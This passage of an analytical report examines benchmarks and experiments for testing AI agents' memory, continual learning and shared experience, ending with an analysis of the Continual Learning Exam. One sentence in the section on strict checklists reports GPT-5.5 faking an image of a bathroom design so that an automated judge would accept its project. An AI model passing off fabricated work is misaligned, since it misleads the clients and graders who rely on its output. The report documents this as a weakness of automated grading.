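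Recall benchmarks can miss differences between memory systems. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) reports that a minimal system, which just searches stored text and adds the matches to the context, does as well as much more complex systems on standard benchmarks. The best design varied across five new tests, which included applying a rule and working out a procedure from demonstrations. When agents had to apply a rule, a system called LangMem did best, and the minimal system succeeded in 40% of cases. Each test has only 20 scenarios, so the 40% is uncertain by about 20 points in either direction.

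The memory-storage score of Hendrycks and colleagues has a similar weakness, since it mostly rewards recall.

### Testing memory through later work

Newer benchmarks measure memory by what the agent does. *MemoryBench* (2025) uses a language model to play a user who comments on the system's work, then tests whether the system improves. Existing memory systems made poor use of this feedback. The paper acknowledges that the simulated user may bias the results. Real managers also often explain less than a language model does.

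*MemoryArena* (2026) divides its tasks into 4,850 steps that take place in different sessions, and later steps depend on information from earlier ones. The best memory methods had low success rates. *Harness the Memory* (2026) repeated part of the test with Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights. On 270 group travel-planning tasks, every kind of memory scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with partial credit. It is hard to judge memory from scores this low, because the model may be unable to plan the trip even with all the facts in front of it. A tester should first supply the relevant information by hand and check that the agent can then do the task.

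Benchmarks have also begun to test whether agents drop false information. *When Does Memory Help?* introduces a test that judges success by the final state of a simulated world. In its hardest part, values change and the agent must act on the latest one. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) presents the Memora benchmark, in which a correct answer must avoid memories that later conversations have made invalid.

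Tests of later work must also keep the agent from finding the answer elsewhere. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) uses repairs to public software projects, whose solutions are on the internet. With unrestricted web access, an agent without memory solved 93% of 344 tasks, often by looking up the solution. The benchmark therefore isolates the agent, runs each task three times without memory, and tests whether memory helps on the 133 tasks it failed at least twice.

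Selecting failed tasks makes sense, but it can make memory appear to help when it doesn't. An agent with an even chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail at least two of three attempts half the time, and it will still have an even chance on the next attempt, with or without memory. The baseline should therefore come from new runs without memory on the selected tasks.

### AgentCL and the relation between tasks

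If memory does not improve later work, the agent may have learned badly, or the earlier work may have contained nothing useful. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) separates these explanations by controlling how tasks relate to each other. In its "compositional" sequences, earlier tasks are designed to produce solutions, evidence or procedures that later tasks can reuse. For example, an agent might first write code that reads a supplier's date format and later need that code to sort invoices. In "naive" sequences, nothing guarantees that earlier work will be useful.

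*Agent Plasticity* (2026) summarizes AgentCL as measuring plasticity, stability and generalization. AgentCL reports separate results for a first pass through the sequence of tasks, a second pass, and new tasks outside the sequence, which presumably correspond to the three measures. Suppose an agent would score 50% on each without memory, but with memory scores 62% on the first pass, 55% on the second and 48% on the new tasks. It learned something useful during the first pass, lost more than half of that advantage by the second, and did slightly worse on new tasks than it would have without memory.

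Shu and colleagues tested several memory designs on coding, online research and language reasoning, all with frozen weights. One was their own MemProbe, which stores past interactions, insights and skills, and filters out experiences that seem unreliable. The naive sequences hardly distinguished between the designs, but the compositional ones showed more clearly which of them learned. On naive sequences and new tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agent worse.

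Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists accuracies from Shu and colleagues of 66.7% for a first pass through the coding tasks, 64.6% for a second pass and 71.7% for new tasks. It does not list the scores without memory, so these figures can't show how much memory helped any agent. Accuracy was highest on the new tasks even though memory tended to help little there, which suggests that those tasks were easier.

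Compositional sequences probably overstate the value of memory in an office, because real tasks don't reliably build on each other. Naive sequences may understate it, since a firm's invoices share cost codes and approvers. Testing on real tasks in the order they arrived would give a more realistic estimate. Adding a compositional sequence would show whether an agent that gained nothing from memory was unable to learn or had nothing to learn from those tasks.

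### What weight updates keep and lose

None of these AgentCL results involves training, so the evidence on updating weights has to come from other experiments, mostly with small models. One is the sparse memory finetuning of Lin and colleagues, which made a 1.3-billion-weight model forget far less than ordinary training did. The method decides which memory slots to update by giving each slot a score:

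score = (slot's share of all slot uses in the new text) × ln((B + 1) / (b + 1))

B is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. If all 1,000 use it, the logarithm is zero and the slot ranks last, because changing it could damage general abilities. If only nine use it, the logarithm is 4.6.

Lin and colleagues also had the model learn from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia, one at a time. Ordinary training and LoRA could learn the material as well as sparse finetuning but again forgot more. Part of this advantage came from the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, because the team used whichever one worked best for each method. When all the methods used the same optimizer, sparse finetuning still forgot less than the others, but more than it did with its best optimizer. *Improving Sparse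 Memory Finetuning* (2026) also found little forgetting with a version that adds memory slots to an existing model, while full training learned little and severely damaged the model's mathematical reasoning.

These experiments are very different from office work. Lin and colleagues filled each training batch with paraphrases of a single fact and then tested the model on that fact. They acknowledge that searching stored documents is the natural solution for such tasks today. They ultimately want an agent that learns from its own mistakes, for example in programming, but they did not test this.

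Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, came closer by teaching skills. Their method uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees an expert's example in its context, while the student sees only the task. The student writes an answer, and training makes the student's probabilities for that answer more like the teacher's. The difference between them is:

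D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

The student's probability for each possible answer is p, and the teacher's is q. Suppose the student gives the net price a probability of 20%, while the teacher, which has seen a correct invoice, gives it 90%. If the tax-inclusive price is the only other possible answer, D is 1.36. Once training has raised the student's probability to 80%, D falls to 0.04. In practice, the team got better results from a version that swaps p and q. Because the student learns from its own answers, training is less likely to change it in ways that the task does not require.

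Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, with seven billion weights. The model learned three skills in sequence, namely answering chemistry questions, choosing software tools and clinical reasoning. It kept the earlier skills as it learned the next, while a model trained to imitate the experts' answers quickly lost them. The team also taught the model about natural disasters of 2025 from some 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles:

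| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Imitating correct answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Reading the right article, no training | 91% | 100% |

The second column uses indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, to test whether the model can use the facts in a new way. Self-distillation did well on both measures but didn't beat a model that had the right article in its context. That comparison overstates how well notes would work in practice, because the experiment always supplied the right article and a real search sometimes fails.

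Self-distillation took about four times as long as imitation training and did not eliminate forgetting. Its success also depends on how well the model learns from examples in its context. On the chemistry questions, it beat imitation by seven points with a 14-billion-weight model and by four points with a seven-billion-weight model, but did worse than imitation with a three-billion-weight model. For an office, the larger problem is that the method needs expert examples, while often the only examples available are a manager's hurried edits. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from flawed examples or users' conversations to future work. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a setting more like a job, in which deployed agents adapt from accumulated experience while the environment changes.

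Test-time training updates a model while it reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, used models of up to three billion weights and texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The model can look back directly at only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it adjusts some of its weights to predict those tokens better, so that it retains something of the text it can no longer see:

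new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient of the prediction error

The gradient shows how the error would change with each weight. Only layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks change, and each of those blocks also has a fixed layer that protects earlier knowledge. Earlier training prepares the starting weights for these updates. As texts grew longer, the three-billion-weight model's predictions kept pace with those of a standard model that attends to all the earlier text, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast.

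However, a model that predicts text well may still do a job poorly, and compression loses details by design. An agent might retain a supplier's usual terms but lose an invoice number. At 10,000 tokens per hour, 128,000 tokens represent less than two days of office work. The model also starts each text from the same initial weights, so nothing carries over to the next unless a developer saves the updated weights.

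The facts in both Lin's and Shenfeld's experiments stayed the same after the model learned them. The results therefore show that training can add knowledge with limited forgetting, but they do not show whether a user could later correct what the model learned.

### A test schedule for users

A user can find out more about a particular agent by testing the same lessons at five points. Twenty lessons would be enough for a first trial if each has one direct question and several tasks where it applies.

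| When to test | What to do | What failure indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Give the agent a new case in the same session | It misunderstood the correction or cannot apply it |
| After unrelated work | Continue the session with other tasks, then return | Newer material pushed the lesson out of the context or interfered with it |
| After a restart | Open a new session and give no reminder | The harness did not save the lesson, or did not retrieve it |
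| After drift | Change some rules and test both affected and unaffected cases | The agent still follows the old rule, or applies the new one too widely |
| After a model upgrade | Keep the notes and replace the model | The lesson was in the old weights, or the new model uses the notes differently |

The order matters because an agent cannot retain a lesson it never learned. Suppose it applies 18 of 20 lessons correctly immediately, 17 after unrelated work and 9 after a restart. Most of the loss follows the restart, so the next step is to check the stored notes. If a lesson is missing, the agent or harness failed to save it. If the note exists but did not reach the context, the search failed. If the note was in the context and the invoice is still wrong, the agent failed to apply it. An agent that learns by training has no such notes, so its developer would have to compare versions from before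 and after each update.

*Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* warns that one-off tests miss how agents reorganise and forget memories over time. Users should therefore repeat the restart test after several weeks, when the agent has more notes to search. Researchers who cannot wait that long can use *SCLATE*, whose simulated clock runs agents through days or weeks of scheduled events.

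The drift test should include two kinds of correction. When a firm changes a rule, invoices from before the change should stay as they are, because the old rule was right at the time. When a manager withdraws a mistaken instruction, the rule was never right, so a good agent should offer to fix the invoices it has already prepared. An agent that only replaces one line in its notes will treat both cases alike. The benchmark by Asawa and colleagues tests the first kind of correction, using a database that changes halfway through.

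After a model upgrade, the user needs to compare the new model with and without the old notes. *VibeMemBench* (2026) has a suitable design. It gives five models the unchanged experience that another model recorded on coding tasks, with four runs per condition and a control without memory. The control is essential because models differ widely in how they use the same memory, as *SCLATE* found. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) similarly reports that smaller models and those optimised for reasoning benefited less from seeing past experience again.

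Suppose the old model gets 60% of invoices right without the notes and 90% with them. If the new model gets 85% without the notes and 88% with them, the notes add little because the model already has most of the information in them. If it gets 60% without the notes and 65% with them, it is failing to use them, and the user should keep the old model until someone has rewritten the notes or adjusted the harness.

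## Testing whether one agent's learning helps another

When a firm upgrades its model, the new model can start with notes that the old one wrote. The firm could also copy those notes to every other agent it runs, so that correcting one agent corrects them all. An experienced human clerk can write a manual or train a colleague, but the colleague still needs months to become as good.

Shared memory is a store or update that makes one agent's experience available to others. A milestone about how fast AI will spread through the economy should probably require it, since teaching one agent and copying the result is much cheaper than teaching a thousand agents separately. A milestone about replacing one clerk should not, because no human clerk could meet that requirement.

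### The argument for pooled learning

Patel argues that copies of an AI, unlike people, could "amalgamate their learnings". If copies worked throughout the economy, one model would in effect be learning every job at once. He thinks this model might quickly become a superintelligence, even without better algorithms. Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical company whose central AI sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn, much as Tesla's driving software learns from millions of drivers. The essay gives its picture of such firms only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

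In December 2025, Patel described a similar idea from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, in which agents learn specialised jobs and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind model" that trains on them in batches. Patel doubts that the first company to make progress on this would pull far ahead, because he expects progress to be gradual and rivals to copy each step.

The argument depends on three assumptions:

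- *Experience can be merged.* One client wants net prices and another wants tax included, so a merged memory has to keep both rules and know when each applies.
- *Experience transfers between jobs.* What an agent learns from one firm's invoices has to help with other firms' invoices, and eventually with legal research.
- *Errors do not spread with it.* If they do, one agent's misunderstanding becomes everyone's.

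Patel casts doubt on transfer in a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he argues that knowledge of how a particular organisation works "simply can't be stuffed into a shared training run". If that knowledge is most of what makes an employee useful, copies at other firms will gain little from it. Pooling could still be valuable for knowledge that accounts departments at many firms have in common. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's first essay, wrote that the rise to superintelligence might be slower if learning from few examples takes a lot of computation.

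Pooling also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 5% chance of misunderstanding a rule. If they learn separately, about five will get it wrong. If one agent learns the rule and the rest copy its note, there is a 5% chance that all 100 get it wrong. The expected number of mistaken agents is the same, but the firm now risks having every invoice wrong at once. It also loses a warning sign because the agents no longer disagree, though one correction now fixes all of them.

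Agents are unlikely to catch such errors by themselves. *Empowering Real-World* (2025), a survey of AI agents in industry, cites evidence that they tend to repeat past experiences that resemble the current task.

### Notes, skills and retraining

Agents can share experience through a common store of notes, a library of skills, or central retraining on many agents' records.

| | Common notes | Skill library | Central retraining |
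|---|---|---|---|
| What others receive | Lessons in text | Written procedures or code | New weights |
| How soon they can use it | At the next task | Once the skill has passed any checks | After the next training cycle, from hours to months |
| What happens to conflicts | The system merges notes or keeps them apart | Each skill needs conditions for its use | Training favours what most records support |
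| Private data | A filter can remove it before sharing | A filter can remove it before sharing | The developer collects the records |
| How to undo a mistake | Delete the note | Withdraw the skill | Retrain, or return to an earlier version |

*XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each agent keeps its own full notes and adds a shortened version of each lesson to a common store. If the lesson closely resembles one existing note, the system merges the two. If it resembles several, the system merges it with the closest only when that match is clearly better than the next. This rule handles duplicates but may not handle contradictions. For example, the system could treat "quote net prices" and "quote prices with tax" as the same lesson because their wording is similar.

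To filter out bad advice, the system records how well tasks went when each note was in the context. It then combines an agent's own results with those of other agents:

score = (own successes + k × others' success rate) / (own uses + k)

Suppose k is 5, and a note has worked 80% of the time for other agents but only once in five uses for this one. Its score is (1 + 4) / (5 + 5), or 0.5. The more the agent uses the note, the more its own results count. However, every note in the context gets the same credit for a result, so a false note can get a good score by appearing next to useful ones.

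Li and colleagues strip the original task, the answer and the full record of the work from each shared lesson, but acknowledge that this does not formally guarantee privacy. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, separate procedures from preferences. In the invoice example, agents would share a note to check how the client wants prices quoted, while the answer, "net", would stay in one user's memory. This separation avoids many conflicts and protects some private information.

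Their system also condenses lessons within each agent's memory before adding them to the shared pool. In a coding test, this produced pools of 1 to 40 notes, compared with more than 460 when agents could only add notes. Agents did better with the smaller pools.

Skill libraries hold more concrete instructions. In *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026), an agent writes a skill after each task, or after each part of one, and stores it as text or as a code function. A firm can test a code function before other agents use it, which is harder with general advice. But concrete instructions fail more easily in a new setting. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that followed commands from the record of a different task and ran into errors because the commands did not fit the new one.

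*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of generating skills on 20 realistic tasks. Every method beat having no skills, but none was best for every task and model. Stronger models did not reliably write better skills, so a firm can't simply have its strongest model write the skill library. The skills helped more with clear, repeatable workflows than with open-ended work.

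Central retraining changes the model for every user, but it needs many records that show the same pattern. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Cursor's autocomplete model uses over 400 million requests a day to learn which suggested edits people accept. As with Composer, one firm's pricing rule would appear in too few records to have much effect on the model.

### A test with four agents

The invoice trial can measure sharing if four agents with the same model and harness process the same new invoices. They differ only in the memory they start with:

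| Memory at the start | Invoices right |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The agent's own, from six weeks at the firm | 70% |
| Another agent's, from six weeks at the firm | 64% |
| Irrelevant notes of equal length | 50% |

First-hand experience adds 20 percentage points and the other agent's memory adds 14, so sharing delivers:

(64 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 70%

Comparing relevant notes with irrelevant ones shows whether the content of the memory matters. In the energy-forecasting experiment by Qin and colleagues, Sonnet's final score improved as much with shuffled notes as with relevant ones. Extra text can also lower performance. *TIDE* (2026) found that several models did worse at a simple navigation game when they could see their earlier moves, possibly because irrelevant details interfered.

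If the agent with irrelevant notes had scored 58%, only 6 of the 14 points would come from relevant content. Measured against the same 58%, first-hand experience would be worth 12 points, so sharing would provide half its benefit. The irrelevant notes should have the same format as the relevant ones and come from equally competent work on an unrelated task, such as scheduling meetings.

The 70% is much less certain than the scores behind it. If each agent handles 200 invoices and the mistakes are independent, the true figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 120%. Narrowing the range to ten points either way would take about 3,400 invoices per agent. The tester should also use notes from several agents, since any one agent may be unusually good or bad at writing them.

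The source of the notes determines what the test can show. If they come from the same firm, the test resembles a handover between colleagues. Using notes from another firm tests whether lessons about invoice work carry over between firms. Testing Patel's claim about learning every job requires notes from a different job. Having a different model write the notes shows whether the lessons depend on the model that learned them.

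A criterion might require the agent with borrowed memory to achieve at least half the gain from first-hand experience and to clearly beat the agent with irrelevant notes. The tester should also check how errors spread. They could plant one false rule in the shared memory, withdraw it a week later, and count how many agents still follow it. Some agents may have copied the rule into their own notes, so deleting the original would not remove their copies.

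### What the experiments found

Two studies report the scores needed to calculate how much of the benefit of an agent's own memory another model's memory delivers. The results range from all of it to less than nothing:

| Agent | Source of the shared memory | No memory | Own memory | Shared memory | Share delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.5% | 54.3% | 51.8% | 11% |
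| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-Coder | 51.5% | 54.3% | 52.8% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5-mini | 48.6% | 51.1% | 50.1% | 60% |
| Qwen3-Coder | GPT-5-mini | 40.2% | 41.3% | 41.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | 57.1% | 59.8% | 55.0% | −78% |

The first four rows come from Kim and colleagues, who averaged results over three coding benchmarks. An agent's own memory added less than three points in each case, so small differences in the scores would change the percentages a lot. Even this memory came from other benchmarks, so these results test transfer between kinds of programming.

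Most of what transferred was good working practice, such as inspecting the files first, respecting the required output format and testing a change before submitting it. Only 5.5% of the benefit came from reusing a particular algorithm. Developers can teach good working practice once, during training, so deployed agents have the least need to share this kind of experience. General advice transferred better than full records of earlier work. Shared memory sometimes did harm, for example when an agent trusted its own superficial checks and missed part of the specification.

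The last row comes from *MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested mathematics and programming. A small model did worse with a larger model's memory than with none. On one set of programming problems, its score fell from 42.7% to 34.1%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the memory mixed useful knowledge with the larger model's own way of reasoning.

Their remedy is to compare different models' attempts at the same problem and record what made the better attempt different. With this memory, the small model averaged 71.6%. Most of the improvement did not depend on sharing, since comparing several of the small model's own attempts already gave 67.5%. The method also needs problems with known answers. An agent receives lessons only from comparisons that included its own attempts, so a newly installed model would have to attempt the old problems before it could benefit.

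Li and colleagues tested their shared store on 301 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires research and the use of tools. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 48.2% correctly without memory, 46.8% with only its local notes, 50.8% with only the shared store, and 52.2% with both. Starting from both, removing the shared store lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, and removing the local notes lowered it by 1.3. These figures suggest that the shared store contributed more, although Li and colleagues conclude that local experience did. Five rival memory systems all scored lower than the model without memory.

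The gain from 48.2% to 52.2% is a difference of 12 questions, which could easily be chance. In a separate check on 45 questions, changing settings that had no effect on which notes the agent received moved its accuracy by as much as 11 points. Accuracy on another 60 questions rose from 40% to 55% as the group sharing its experience grew from two agents to eight. The larger group had also practised on four times as many questions, so the improvement may come from more experience rather than more agents.

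Hu and colleagues give the clearest evidence on when sharing helps. They divided records of website tasks among 20 simulated users so that no user's agent had experience of the websites it would be tested on. With Qwen 3.6-27B, the agents got 36.9% of steps right without memory, 43.1% with memory of their own experience, and 47.2% when they could also use other users' experience. Three other models gained 2.4 to 3.8 points from sharing. But when almost every agent had its own experience of the website it was tested on, sharing added nothing for Qwen.

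The quality of the experience mattered just as much. Those records came from human demonstrations, and when Hu and colleagues replaced them with the agents' own, less reliable attempts, scores fell by 5.9 points with sharing and by 1.5 without it. The 4.4-point difference is about as large as the whole benefit of sharing. Deployed agents would mostly share this less reliable experience.

Sharing preferences did more obvious harm. In a coding test with the model Gemma 4, agents averaged 56.2 out of 100 with their own memory, 57.6 when they also shared procedures, and 50.1 when they could see other users' preferences as well. Each preference had a label showing whose it was, but agents sometimes applied preferences to the wrong user.

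The evidence for pooled learning is thin, but it supports modest gains when one agent lacks relevant experience and another has good experience of similar work. None of these experiments tested whether lessons carry over from one occupation to another, whether what separate agents have learned can be merged into one set of weights, or how a mistake spreads through a group over several months. Patel's argument depends on all three going well. For now, anyone who claims that agents learn from each other should state how similar the agents' work was and whether a person had checked the experience they shared.

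## Testing agents on a sequence of professional assignments

Most experiments on memory, whether an agent's own or shared, use short tasks such as programming problems or steps on a website. Office jobs consist of larger assignments, many of which build on earlier ones. The best-known tests of office work use assignments of a realistic size, but these assignments don't build on one another.

### One finished job at a time

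OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on tasks drawn from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years' experience. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote for a client from a price list. Experts compare the AI's files with a professional's and choose the better version or declare a tie. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the tasks take people about seven hours on average. As of February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest score, winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%.

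*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 240 real projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, mostly visual work such as 3D models, videos and web design. Half of the projects took less than about 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI, which helped create the test, but some long ones raise the average to 29 hours. Human judges decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. At the test's release, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

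The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026) dates the top result to July 2026 but gives it as 16.1%. Better models account for only part of the increase, because the newer agents also had stronger harnesses, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft.

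In both tests, the agent gets everything it needs in one brief and delivers its work once. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to indicate a good assistant for isolated tasks rather than a replacement for an employee. A fixed agent, which keeps nothing between sessions, could score 100% on either test. Longer projects would not solve this, because even a 60-hour project is a single job, and models on the Remote Labor Index did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

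### Five assignments for one chip team

The *Continual Learning Exam*, released in October 2026, tests agents on connected assignments. More than 50 practitioners wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 professional roles. Each task consists of five assignments, or levels, for the same role. The agent gets real working files, including duplicates and documents that contradict each other, and uses simulated versions of 19 applications, such as email and GitHub. Anything it changes in an application stays changed for the rest of the task.

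In one task, a team's chip contains an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor core. Newer versions fix bugs and security flaws, and the team has to decide what to do about them.

| Level | Assignment | What the agent needs from earlier levels | Checklist items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out what would change if the team moved to the newest version, and which fixes affect its chip | Nothing | 25 |
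| 2 | Find out whether a counter of completed instructions can be trusted, by running a test program on a simulated core | The list of fixes | 26 |
| 3 | Add the fixes to the old core and show that nothing else has changed | The finding that one fix needs a signal the old core lacks, and the level 2 test cases | 28 |
| 4 | Show which security fixes matter, so that the security architect can approve the patched core | The list of fixes, rechecked for a new prototype, and the level 3 patches | 32 |
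| 5 | Write bug notices for customers of two chips already sold, one of which has an even older core | The tests from levels 2 and 4 | 36 |

The main thing a sequence adds is a test of whether the agent can use its own earlier work. At level 4, the agent has to know that it once made a list of fixes, find it, and check whether it still holds for the new prototype. If level 4 were a separate test, the brief would have to include that list.

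The agent never sees the checklist, and it passes a level only if its work satisfies every item. Passing unlocks the next level. If the agent fails and has no submissions left, the task ends and the remaining levels count as failed. Every agent attempted all 120 tasks twice. In the first run, the agent had one submission per level. In the second, an agent that failed learned which section of the checklist it had failed, but not which item, and could submit once more. A busy manager might give the same kind of feedback, saying that something is wrong with the cost codes without saying what.

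Later levels can draw on five kinds of knowledge: how to use the tools, earlier data and documents, strategies that worked, users' preferences, and the rules of the profession. The chip task depends mainly on earlier data and documents. The agent made these files itself and can still open them during the task, so even a fixed agent might complete each level by rereading its old work. Many office workers work this way, but it tests how well the agent keeps files more than what it remembers. In 88 of the 120 tasks, the instructions or checklists refer to files from an earlier level. A preference that a user mentions once and nobody writes down would be a stricter test of what the agent itself retains.

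Requiring a pass at each level also means the exam can't measure how well agents recover from their own undetected mistakes. Every agent that reaches level 3 has correct results from levels 1 and 2, at least according to the grader. In an office, a list with one missing fix might go out, and nobody would notice the omission until months later.

### What the agents achieved

The team tested 17 combinations of four harnesses and 11 models. The models' weights stayed frozen, but each harness could carry notes and skills from one task to the next. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best. With one submission, it passed 42.17% of levels and completed all five levels in 24 of the 120 tasks. With two, it passed 47.67% of levels and completed 28 tasks. The median agent with two submissions passed level 1 in 62.5% of tasks but completed all five levels in only 8.3%.

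These two measures can rank agents differently. In the second run, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, both in OpenAI's Codex harness, each passed 33.17% of levels. Sol completed 21 whole tasks and Terra 15, but Sol's run cost $211 and Terra's $83. A firm that wants whole tasks completed might prefer Sol, but it could save money with Terra if its employees will take over the unfinished tasks.

Of the 17 agents, 16 passed more levels in the second run, with a median increase of 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 13.2 points and went from 8 completed tasks to 23. Opus 5 passed level 1 in 95 tasks in the first run and in 103 in the second, which allowed an extra submission. If its 25 failures in the first run had been bad luck, a second attempt with the same chance of success would have fixed about 20 of them even without feedback, but the increase was only eight. The comparison is rough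 because the figures come from separate runs, but it suggests that Opus 5 usually failed because the task involved something it could not do or did not notice, even when told where to look.

A newer model does not always do better. In the same harness and with two submissions, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed fewer levels (30.7%) than its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash (33.7%).

### The same model in two harnesses

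The team ran six models in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, which makes it possible to compare these two harnesses directly. The table gives the share of levels passed with two submissions:

| Model | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 33.7% | 24.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 30.0% | 21.2% |
| Hy3 | 27.3% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 26.7% | 19.8% |
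| GLM 5.3 | 24.0% | 11.5% |
| **Average** | **28.2%** | **16.8%** |

Hermes-Agent won with every model. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed almost three times as many levels in it as in OpenClaw.

Much of Hermes-Agent's lead over OpenClaw appears at level 1, before an agent has any earlier level to build on, so the overall scores alone don't establish that it learns better. On average, the six models passed level 1 in 63% of tasks with Hermes-Agent and 45% with OpenClaw. In tasks where they passed level 1, they went on to pass an average of 1.2 more levels with Hermes-Agent and 0.9 with OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent's advantage in the later levels is therefore smaller than its overall lead. It also used almost twice as many tokens, partly because agents that got further had more work to do.

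### What a strict checklist does to the score

A level has about 27 checklist items on average. Suppose an agent gets each item right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of passing one level is:

0.99²⁷ ≈ 76%

Completing a task requires about 135 correct items:

0.99¹³⁵ ≈ 26%

A human professional who got 99% of items right would also complete only about a quarter of the tasks. Opus 5 completed 20% with one submission, which corresponds to getting 98.8% of items right under the same assumptions. Its actual accuracy is probably lower, because an agent that misreads one file may fail ten items at once but lose only one level.

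The checklists also get longer, from an average of 19 items at level 1 to 37 at level 5. For an agent with 99% accuracy per item, the added length alone would lower the pass rate from 83% to 69%. A decline over the five levels is therefore not enough to show that an agent has trouble building on earlier work.

Such strictness suits some assignments better than others. A bug notice that names the wrong chip could do real harm, even if its other 35 items are correct. For a report with one badly labelled chart, it seems fairer to ask whether a client would accept the work, as the Remote Labor Index does. Publishing the share of correct items next to the pass rate would show how close an agent came to passing.

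Strict checklists also magnify the grader's mistakes. The exam's grader is an AI agent, which agreed with human graders on 96.9% of a sample of 732 items. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every item, a perfect submission with 19 items would pass only about 55% of the time. Opus 5 passed level 1 in 79% of tasks with one submission, so the errors must be concentrated in a few submissions or mostly let bad work through. Reporting how often the grader wrongly passes or fails a whole level would be more informative.

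The Center for AI Safety found an automated judge less reliable on the Remote Labor Index, where it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. Grading the exam is easier because the people who wrote each item also specified the expected result and where to find the evidence.

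### Which tasks reach the fifth level

For each level, we can also calculate how often Opus 5 passed among the tasks that got that far. With two submissions, the results were:

| Level | Tasks that reached it | Tasks that passed | Pass rate | Average checklist items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% | 19 |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% | 22 |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% | 26 |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% | 31 |
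| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% | 37 |

The rise from 66% at level 2 to 85% at level 4 may come from selection rather than from the agent learning more about each project. The tasks at level 4 are only those in which Opus 5 had already passed three levels, so they are probably the ones that suit it best.

This selection can raise pass rates by itself. Suppose an agent learns nothing, passes each level of half the tasks 90% of the time, and passes each level of the other half 50% of the time. Its pass rate is 70% at level 1 but 87% at level 5, because few of the harder tasks survive that long. Across the exam's 17 agents, the median pass rate among surviving tasks similarly rose from 55% at level 2 to 80% at level 5. The team warns that this does not mean the later assignments are easier. Some of the figures are also based on very few tasks. One agent's 100% pass rate at level 5 came from only two tasks.

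The drop from 86% to 66% at level 2 is more informative, because selection should have pushed the rate up and three extra checklist items can't explain such a large fall. Level 2 is the first level where assignments can depend on earlier work, so Opus 5 may have had trouble using that work. Or the second assignments may be harder, since the designers wanted difficulty to increase with each level.

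The exam already lets a tester start an agent at any level by supplying the files the agent would otherwise have produced. Starting an agent at level 2 in all 120 tasks would show how hard the level 2 assignments are for an agent that has not done level 1. Starting at level 4 would give a pass rate for all 120 tasks rather than only the 47 that reached that level.

### The missing run without memory

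None of these scores measures how much the agents learned. An agent with a very capable model could pass 48% of levels by treating each assignment as new and reading the available files. The difference between the two runs does not measure learning either, because the second run added feedback and a chance to revise. An agent that corrects its report after a hint may make the same mistake in the next task.

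The team acknowledges that isolating the effect of what agents retained across tasks would take another run, similar to the stateless runs of Asawa and colleagues, with the harness reset before each task and everything else unchanged. Opus 5 passed 286 levels with its notes. If it passed 280 after such resets, experience from earlier tasks would have added only one percentage point, while a result of 200 would mean it had added 14. Opus 5's run with two submissions cost $721 and took 59 hours, so a research group could afford this extra run.

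Resetting the agent before each task would measure whether experience with one task, such as the chip project, helps with a later one, such as an audit. To measure learning within the chip project, the tester would have to reset the agent before each level and leave its files in place. Notes could plausibly help a lot within a project and not at all between projects, because the exam covers so many different roles. That would still be good enough for most employers, who seldom ask one person to do such different jobs.

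### An intern's second day

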